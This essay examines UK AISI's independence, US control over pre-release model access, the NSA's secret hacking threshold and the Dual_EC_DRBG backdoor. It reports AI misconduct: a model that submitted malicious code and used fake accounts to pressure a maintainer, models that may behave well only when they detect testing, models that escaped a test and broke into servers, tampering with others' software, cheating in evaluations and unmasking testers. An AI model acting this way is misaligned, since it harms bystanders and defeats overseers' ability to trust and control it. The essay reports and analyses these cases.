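The best evidence that AISI tells the public awkward facts comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, its staff were testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then used fake accounts to press its maintainer to approve the code.

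AISI published its investigation in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. AISI had left the model's internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. It said that no harm resulted, and it reran the scenario to find out what had happened. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm does not explain the attacks well.

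XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models attacked less. Anthropic credits better training, while AISI gives more weight to the possibility that the models detected that they were being tested. AISI's explanation is worse for Anthropic, because a model that behaves well only when tested could behave badly in ordinary use.

AISI acted against its own interest when it revealed that its test had reached an innocent person and disputed a flattering account from Anthropic, whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic had withheld a new model from AISI only the month before, so AISI had reason to be tactful.

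Still, AISI may not have had much choice about disclosure. The developer could see the malicious code and the accounts, and might have worked out where they came from. AISI's willingness to report an accident is good evidence that it doesn't hide things merely to protect its reputation or Anthropic's. It is much weaker evidence of what AISI would do if GCHQ asked it to keep quiet about a militarily useful ability.

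### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's letter of 29 November 2026, from de Zoete and Burnikell, bears on a different part of the chain of command because it was useful to the prime minister. Burnham was preparing to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. On 30 November he read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs, and Downing Street published it that afternoon.

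In the passages Burnham read, transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors say that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They call it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build better AI without human involvement. They also believe, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a further passage, in which the directors say that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

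The newspaper's report, from Reuters, also attributes to AISI the view that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment after he had finished reading the passage. The difference is small, but it shows how a finding can sound more certain as others repeat it. The experts wrote that they were highly uncertain, but Reuters reported the prime minister's comment as their conclusion.

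Publishing the letter was a good defence against this, since anyone could compare it with the speech. The letter was also partly inconvenient for the government, which wants to sell Britain as a place to build AI and gains little from its own experts saying that nobody has shown safety methods will work. But Burnham had taken "considerable advice" before he spoke, and he used the letter to open a diplomatic campaign, announcing four principles for AI in the same session. The letter arrived the day before he needed it, so a foreign government could reasonably accept it as honest scientific opinion and still question its timing.

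### How Britain lost access to new models

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies show it a model, and that only legislation could change that. Until the summer of 2026, companies' goodwill was mostly enough to get it access. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

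In the same month as that boast, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models. The next speaker in the Lords complained that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. Commerce lifted the order by the end of June, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans.

In July the White House began deciding which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful hacking models, according to CNBC's sources. The two companies had previously chosen the partners for these access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

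At the start of September AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, says this was the first time AISI had missed testing an Anthropic model before release. When the opposition politician Ed Davey asked about it in the Commons on 9 September, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but might also help keep the country safer. The Cabinet Office pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra and said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic.

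Anthropic at first gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It had not linked the decision to the July test, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted, although the timing raised the suspicion that it was punishing AISI for what the test had revealed. Its announcement of the model offered another explanation, that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and Anthropic was working with the American government to extend access to others at home and abroad.

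On 22 September, the day Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

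A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said, "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer, since at least 9 September.

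### How good was the American reason?

The stated reason is serious. A model that finds software flaws quickly is most dangerous in the weeks before the software's owners fix them, and a government will naturally want to protect its own networks first. The more people who have the model during those weeks, the greater the risk of a leak.

It is harder to accept that this was settled policy for every new model. AISI had access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release. American agencies may have finished with those models first, which would make the official's statement true. If they had not, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

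The reason also fits poorly with an alliance, because British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software as American ones and need the same head start. Even a short delay matters to AISI, because its testing often starts close to launch. If American agencies use up the remaining time, AISI can test only the public version, too late for the developer to fix anything before release. If only selected American organisations may use a model, AISI can't test it even after release.

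AISI's ties to GCHQ and other British security agencies might have made Washington more cautious. Those ties make AISI a trusted partner, but they could also let a foreign intelligence service, even a friendly one, learn about vulnerabilities in American networks. No official has given this as a reason for the delay, and no one has reported that the Pentagon or the NSA asked for it. The episode is therefore evidence that national security concerns can cut off an evaluator's access, but not that a military buyer was responsible.

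### Depending on another state's companies

Sunak wanted someone other than the AI companies to test their models, but in September 2026 the US government decided when AISI could have access to them. AISI's independence from Anthropic and OpenAI is worth less if Washington can tell the companies what to share.

This gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the American administration as well as with the companies. If a British report embarrassed the White House, AISI might lose access to the next model, and its staff would realise this without being threatened. Its October report on Mythos 5 suggests that they had not become timid about Anthropic. AISI has not published anything comparable that the American government would have preferred to keep quiet.

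Withholding models can also distort AISI's public record, even if AISI is honest. Suppose American companies release ten leading models in a year and Washington withholds from AISI the two that are best at hacking. AISI could test the other eight without error and publish everything, and its results would still understate what AI could do.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is still "uniquely placed" to be an honest broker, partly because it doesn't belong to either of the AI superpowers. The September episode gives this view some support, since Washington treated AISI as a foreign organization. But a broker also needs access to the facts. Officials in Beijing might accept that AISI's staff don't work for the Americans but still doubt that they have seen the models that matter. That seems to me a bigger weakness than Cavanaugh and Camilleri allow.

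They do suggest a way to depend less on access. AISI could help build a British industry of private AI testers, and it could study verification, the ways to check what a developer or a state is doing without taking its word for it. Neither would require access to an unreleased American model. But early access to new models lets AISI warn developers in time to fix faults, and few other governments have it. Giving up that access would make AISI less vulnerable to Washington, but also less useful.

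A British law to compel access would only partly help. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company caught between a British order and an American request could delay its British launch. Britain could also try to develop leading models itself. The minister who spoke in the Lords in June said the government was putting £1.6 billion into British AI, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. If that ever produced a rival to OpenAI, AISI would have a model that no foreign government could withhold, but it would also have a leading British company to protect.

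One of Burnham's four principles is that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies. An expert working inside Anthropic would be harder to shut out than one in London waiting for access to a model. But a British expert would still need the company's permission to work there, and probably the US government's.

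## Who sets the danger threshold and who sees the results

In September 2026, American officials asked to review new models before AISI saw them. The request matched the sequence of access that President Trump had set in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June. The order also put the NSA in charge of a secret threshold separating dangerous models from ordinary ones. A week after the signing, the press learned that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested.

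### What the order asks for

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack, and a voluntary framework for developers to show certain models to the government early. The framework covers models that reach a certain level on the benchmark, which are called "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order itself never defines this term.

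| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark | Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Set the threshold | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others in the Defense Department |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser and NIST |
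| Choose trusted partners | Developers together with the federal government | Nobody named |

The Commerce Department takes part only through NIST, which advises on the benchmark and the framework. The NSA director isn't required to consult the department on the threshold. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI had been testing models' hacking skills since 2024.

Developers who volunteer bring in a model that is still under development to find out whether it is covered. If it is, they give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and they help choose those partners. The order promises protection for trade secrets, but it doesn't specify whether "access" means the model's weights or only the chance to use it, or which agencies get it.

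The 30 days come before the first release to any outside organisation, which may be well before the public release. The government therefore gets a model first, followed by the trusted partners and then everyone else. The order says only that early access should promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, which suggests partners such as banks, hospitals and power companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, August 2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. AISI may have to wait a month for a model even if it qualifies, and until the public release if it doesn't.

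The order rules out requiring a licence to release a model. But ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce made Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, so companies deciding whether to volunteer knew that the government could make a company that displeased it withdraw its models.

### One agency as rule-maker and judge

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert can catch a mistake, and Liu thinks this makes the framework less credible.

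The order's wording supports the first half of the objection better than the second. It directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" and to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", then adds that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". This most naturally means that the director sets the threshold. Liu takes the sentence to cover verdicts on particular models as well. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) instead takes it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. The framework may specify who judges each model, but it is secret too.

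A low threshold would bring more models to the government before anyone else had them. That would suit an agency that wants to use them, and three days after the order Trump issued a memorandum telling the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". But a low threshold would also suit a cautious agency, and the NSA has government networks to protect. Even if the NSA published the threshold, outsiders could not tell from the number alone which motive had mattered more.

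The best argument for using the NSA is that hardly anyone else in government could do the job. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models by attacking them. That is probably too strong, since CAISSI also tests them, but CAISSI is far smaller. Liu proposes keeping the NSA, adding outside assessors from research centres that the Defense Department already funds, and leaving the final decision with the agencies.

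### The case for a secret threshold

If the threshold were published, spies would know which models were worth stealing, and a hostile state would know how good its own models had to be. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train a model to score just below the threshold. The tests themselves may also be dangerous, since a realistic hacking exercise can contain a working method of attack.

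Publishing the questions would also spoil them, so AISI keeps some of its tests confidential. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds AI tests, told FedScoop that a trustworthy test has to use material no model has seen (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

Yet Scale published a good deal about the test he was describing without revealing questions that would help a poisoner. DualChem, which Scale built with CAISSI and announced in October, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale withheld data but reported results for about 30 frontier models. They answered correctly about half the time, and the best did so about two-thirds of the time. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered.

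A threshold is harder to split in this way because the number itself is the secret. But once a model is public, anyone can measure much of its hacking ability with public tests. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. So a secret threshold mainly protects knowledge about unreleased models. It also means that nobody outside the government would notice if officials changed the threshold to catch one company's model or spare another's.

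These arguments apply to the benchmark and the threshold, but they are much weaker for the framework's procedural rules, such as how a bank becomes a trusted partner or what a company must promise before taking part.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not describe it publicly. An official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". White House staff then went through the contents with invited companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, while uninvited companies learned nothing.

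On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. It sued them on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Its *Complaint* (2026) expressly leaves out the classified benchmark and the threshold.

The complaint contrasts the government's silence with the AI industry's recent disclosures. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy argues that people working to prevent another such escape cannot find out whether the government's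 review tests for one.

The White House science office responded quickly at first, releasing 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing legible in them except the names of officials. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused it on 30 October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

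Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list of what the government withheld, 30 records with 60 pages in all:

- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, with legal discussion, which the government gave as its record of the framework's legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies naming the partners they had clearance to give early access to.

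The government has a fair case for withholding some of this. Lawyers' advice is usually privileged, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal the model. The case for withholding the framework is less clear. Officials cited, among other grounds, the national security exemption, which covers properly classified information, but in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or part of it may refer to the secret benchmark. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

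The earliest message about trusted partners is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was already approving partners before it had finished the document meant to govern their selection. It may have had a draft to work from, but Liu found no published criteria in October either, which would leave a rejected company with no standard to appeal to.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

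The Wall Street Journal broke the news about CAISI's reports on 9 June. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. They were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing but share the results only within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

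An earlier sign of retreat came in May, when the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, as Transformer notes in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June, before the August date ABC News gives for Congress's questions about the halt. He welcomed the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He wrote that open findings help American researchers, and he praised CAISI for showing businesses the security weaknesses of Chinese models, reasons that had little to do with neutrality.

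The AP's reporting by November that the office had stopped publishing its research was too sweeping. NIST lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, the joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 a week later, and one on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The office has also published advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users, which is open for comment until February 2027.

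The list contains no report on an American model, and every assessment of a particular model since the June instruction concerns a Chinese one. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes American models only for comparison. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the text does not name.

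The June instruction can't be the whole explanation, because this pattern is older. The British and American institutes published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and NIST lists no later report of that kind. CAISI's big assessments in September 2025 and May 2026 were both of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Some of the imbalance has an innocent explanation, which is that DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI needs nobody's permission to test them. CAISI gets access to unreleased American models through agreements with the companies, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for publishing the results.

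Someone who read only CAISI's public reports from 2026 would learn a lot about the faults of Chinese AI and very little about those of American AI. CAISI's scores may well be accurate, but officials could create that impression without changing any of them.

### What AISI publishes

Only the British government publishes assessments of named American models. In spring 2026, its AI Security Institute published separate reports on the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish.

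In its most telling report, published on 28 September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, tampered without permission with software that other people rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI published this finding about a leading American product four days after Politico revealed the White House's request, when it might have seemed prudent to stay silent.

AISI also publishes findings that reflect badly on its own work. In July it disclosed that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which gives readers a reason to treat its scores with care. In April it described how an AI agent, confined to a test environment meant to be anonymous, had worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its staff.

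What AISI doesn't publish is harder to study, but its report titles follow a pattern. The 2026 reports on named models are about hacking and misbehaviour. None is devoted to how much a particular model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although AISI tests for that. AISI publishes general studies instead, such as October's work on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a scientific paper. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise plots progress over time, for example in the skills a model would need to copy itself.

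There is a sensible reason to draw the line there. A ranking of models by how much they help with poisoning would be useful mostly to poisoners. A ranking by hacking skill also helps criminals, but a hospital that reads it can speed up its software updates. But the same line would suit an intelligence agency that wanted to keep certain findings secret, and we can't tell from AISI's list of titles whether an agency ever asked it to withhold any.

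### Fixing a flaw or keeping it

An agency that learns of a software flaw can have it fixed or keep it secret for its own use. Fixing the flaw also protects the state's enemies, but if the agency keeps it secret, the state's own hospitals remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. Security officials call this the equities problem because different parts of the government have a stake, or equity, in each choice.

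The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, and the White House published its charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day, and they have five more to declare an interest and say whether they agree with the first agency's recommendation. If the agencies can't agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. It weighs how many people use the software and how badly an attack could hurt them against how useful the flaw is to spies, soldiers and police. Each year the board reviews any flaws it has kept secret. Agencies can keep some flaws out of this process because of agreements with foreign partners or sensitive operations.

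Britain's process, which GCHQ described in 2018, is more internal. GCHQ presumes it will tell the maker about a flaw. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre consider each case. If they disagree, the case goes to a GCHQ board whose chair usually comes from the centre, and the hardest cases can reach the foreign secretary. A senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees how the process works.

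The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, has a seat on the American board and can vote on what happens to a single software flaw. But Executive Order 14409 gives it no say in the danger threshold for a model that might find thousands of flaws. The order also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to find and confirm software flaws and get them fixed. Treasury had to consult the NSA in setting it up. The order does not bar agencies from using what they learn there before a flaw is fixed.

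AI also weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a secret stock of flaws within a year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of staying secret for five years. If widely available models raised the rate to 50% a year, the chance would fall to about 3%. An agency that kept the flaw secret would then leave its own country exposed for an advantage that would probably not last.

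### The encryption findings

The hardest case so far began in the summer of 2026. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. The New York Times reported that the request came from the NSA, which also wanted to limit further research to a small team coordinating with it.

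VandeHei could not establish whether every company stopped. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They announced no pause but had restricted access to the details and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

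Neither country's equities process fits this case well. A software maker can usually repair a flaw in its product in days or weeks. No single maker can repair a weakness in the mathematics of encryption, and replacing the encryption means changing a vast number of systems over several years. Publishing the details immediately could expose everyone before they could protect themselves. The government also isn't the only one that knows the details, because the companies found the weaknesses and could publish them.

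The NSA had a defensive reason to ask for a pause. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research from the companies, which handle their own security. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it would gain if only a few people, all in touch with the agency, understood the weakness.

The NSA's later conduct is some evidence that its motive was defensive. In early December it publicly urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption and issued instructions for doing so, earlier than even the companies had expected. An agency that cared only about reading other people's messages would not hurry them into better encryption. The evidence is limited, because the warning left out the details of the weakness and organisations will take years to act on it. In the meantime the NSA could help its own side switch while reading the traffic of those who had not.

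The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement supports this argument, because if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third group, possibly a Chinese one, could do so too.

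VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or give reasons, and some may be the withdrawals made public in June. If he is right, the officially voluntary review works in some cases like the compulsory licence that the order rules out.

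VandeHei considers the government's handling of the encryption scare smart and proactive, and it may well be right to hold back a model that could break the internet's encryption. But an outsider who hears that a model's release has been delayed can't tell whether the NSA found it too dangerous for the public or too useful to share. Either way, the company would still have the model, and the order doesn't specify whether the government's access ends if the model is never released.

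## The NSA's part in American encryption standards

In 2006 NIST, relying on the NSA's technical judgement, published a standard for generating random numbers that very probably contained a backdoor in a part the NSA had supplied. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, warns that testing AI could expose NIST to political pressure and end its long record of neutrality. That worry is reasonable, but the 2006 standard had already damaged the record.

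A 2002 law required NIST to consult the NSA on security standards, and the NSA's help has often been worth having. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, describes good and bad examples in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. In the 1970s, the NSA changed some internal components, called S-boxes, in the first federal encryption standard, DES, and argued for a shorter key. Outsiders suspected both changes and couldn't tell at the time which strengthened the standard and which weakened it. Years later, academics discovered a new method of attack and realised that the new S-boxes protected against it. But the shorter key did weaken the standard. By Felten's account, it went from 64 bits to 56, which left an attacker only 1/256 as many keys to try.

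### How the backdoor works

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers behind a secret key can work out the key. Computers usually start with a little true randomness and use a formula to expand it into a long stream of numbers. The 2006 standard offered four formulas, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG.

This formula uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy a certain equation, with a rule for adding any two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P together gives the point sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even if s has more than 70 digits, but there is no publicly known practical way for an ordinary computer to find s from P and sP.

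Dual_EC_DRBG has two fixed, public points, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes every round. In each round it calculates sQ, drops the first 16 bits of that point's x-coordinate and outputs the rest. It also calculates sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the next s.

Normally, someone who sees the output can't get from sQ to sP. But suppose they know a number d such that P = dQ:

1. They try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half give a point on the curve, and one of these has the same x-coordinate as sQ.
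2. They multiply each point by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
3. The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which candidate is right, and from then on they can calculate everything the generator will produce.

Whoever made Q could easily know d by picking a secret number e, setting Q = eP and calculating d from e. The resulting Q would look like any other point, so nobody could tell by examining it whether its maker knew d.

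The attack works on real systems because web servers send some random numbers openly and use others as secret keys. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe how they and several colleagues replaced the NSA's points with their own, so that they knew d, and attacked widely used software. With a cluster of 16 processors, they broke a connection in under three seconds in the easiest case and about three hours in one of the harder ones.

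### The warnings NIST received

John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence made from a random private key. He said Q could also have been made in a way that left nobody knowing the private key, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't seen why this mattered.

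By 2005, the banking standards committee drafting a parallel version of the standard, whose members included NIST and the NSA, knew that Dual EC DRBG could contain a backdoor. The NSA said it had generated the algorithm's points in a "secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification. Kelsey recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the threat did not seem real. NIST added instructions for generating new points but recommended against doing so, and only products with the original points could be certified. As far as Kelsey knows, nobody ever generated their own.

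In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's output was biased, which alone should have disqualified it. Discarding more bits of each output would have fixed the bias and made the backdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST had no elliptic curve expert on its staff, and Kelsey had written in a draft that the subject was beyond "the limit of my competence".

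In 2005, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also published a standard containing the generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. The American delegation had objected to the whole of ISO's draft standard on random numbers and offered a 153-page replacement that included the generator.

In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, gave the public warning at a cryptography conference. Their presentation, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, explained the attack and reported that 32 bytes of output had been enough every time they tried it. They were careful not to accuse NIST of planting a backdoor, and said they didn't know whether the designer had the secret number. That November, Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone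 knew the secret number and kept the generator in the standard. This was a poor test, because knowing the number would leave no trace in the standard.

### The 2013 disclosures

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) summarises reports of an NSA programme that cost $250 million a year and aimed, among other things, to insert vulnerabilities into commercial systems and influence standards. The New York Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in RSA's encryption software.

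Within days of the September reports, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. In April 2014 it removed the generator from a draft of the revised standard, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (quoted in Techdirt, *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations*, 2014). The final version followed in 2015, eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

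Nobody has published the secret number, so the case against the NSA is circumstantial. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency only wanted the generator for its own use and had told NIST that others could choose their own points. But the certification rule made that choice almost worthless to companies selling to the government. George's account also doesn't explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q or why it paid RSA.

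The experts who advised NIST's committee differed somewhat. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that NIST or the NSA had deliberately tried to weaken the generator, though he was judging from NIST's account of events. The NSA sent nobody to the meeting, and the experts could not see NIST's correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it. Felten's conclusion fits the evidence better than Lipner's.

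### What NIST changed

Felten did not think that NIST had knowingly helped the NSA. A NIST employee told the experts that NIST had asked whether Dual_EC_DRBG had a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise anything that could have one. Asking the second question would have kept Dual_EC_DRBG out of the standard even if the NSA had been honest.

In July 2014 the committee recommended that NIST keep taking the NSA's advice but be able to assess and reject it. To do this, NIST would need to hire more cryptographers, involve outside experts and seek changes to its duty to consult the NSA where that duty hindered good standards. The committee's chairman doubted that NIST had the resources for all this and called the job "mission impossible", according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

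NIST (2015) replied with several reforms:

- It would publish all comments on draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it.
- People could appeal if NIST had not followed its own procedures, though they could not appeal against the technical content of a standard.
- It put another $6 million into its work on cryptography and related security.
- It would rewrite its memorandum of understanding with the NSA.

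The memorandum required a joint group, drawn equally from the two agencies, to review security techniques for civilian systems before the public saw them. Under the 1989 version, if the agencies disagreed, either could refer the dispute to the defence and commerce secretaries, and the agencies could not proceed until it was settled. Felten thought people might have read this as giving the NSA a veto. A 2010 version had already dropped the dispute procedure but kept the joint review.

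These reforms improved NIST's defences where it writes the standard, but they don't help much with the secret hacking threshold under Executive Order 14409, which the NSA's director sets.

### The unexplained seeds

The scandal also made people more suspicious of an older NIST standard. In 2000 NIST recommended 15 elliptic curves for digital signatures, and some of them now secure much of the web. For many of the curves, the standard printed a long number called a "seed", which anyone could run through a public scrambling function to check that it produced the curve. But the NSA had supplied the seeds, and nobody outside the agency knew how it had chosen them.

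Felten illustrated the worry by supposing that the NSA secretly knew how to break one in a million of the curves that passed every public test. The scrambling function would stop it from picking a weak curve directly, but it could find one by trying about a million seeds. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says people suspected a backdoor "not without reason", given what the NSA had done with Dual_EC_DRBG.

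According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, made the seeds from a joke phrase, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgot the wording. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the phrase.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that one of the company's models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number function started from a computer's clock, not to a phrase. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves, was the 1,842nd the program tried in a run that began on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 Universal Time.

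This discovery makes a backdoor much less likely because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Valsorda generously assumes that the NSA could have started from any second in 1997 or 1998 and used any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, which gives about a billion possibilities. Bernstein and Lange's hypothetical method for planting a weak curve needed about a trillion times as many, so the discovery rules it out.

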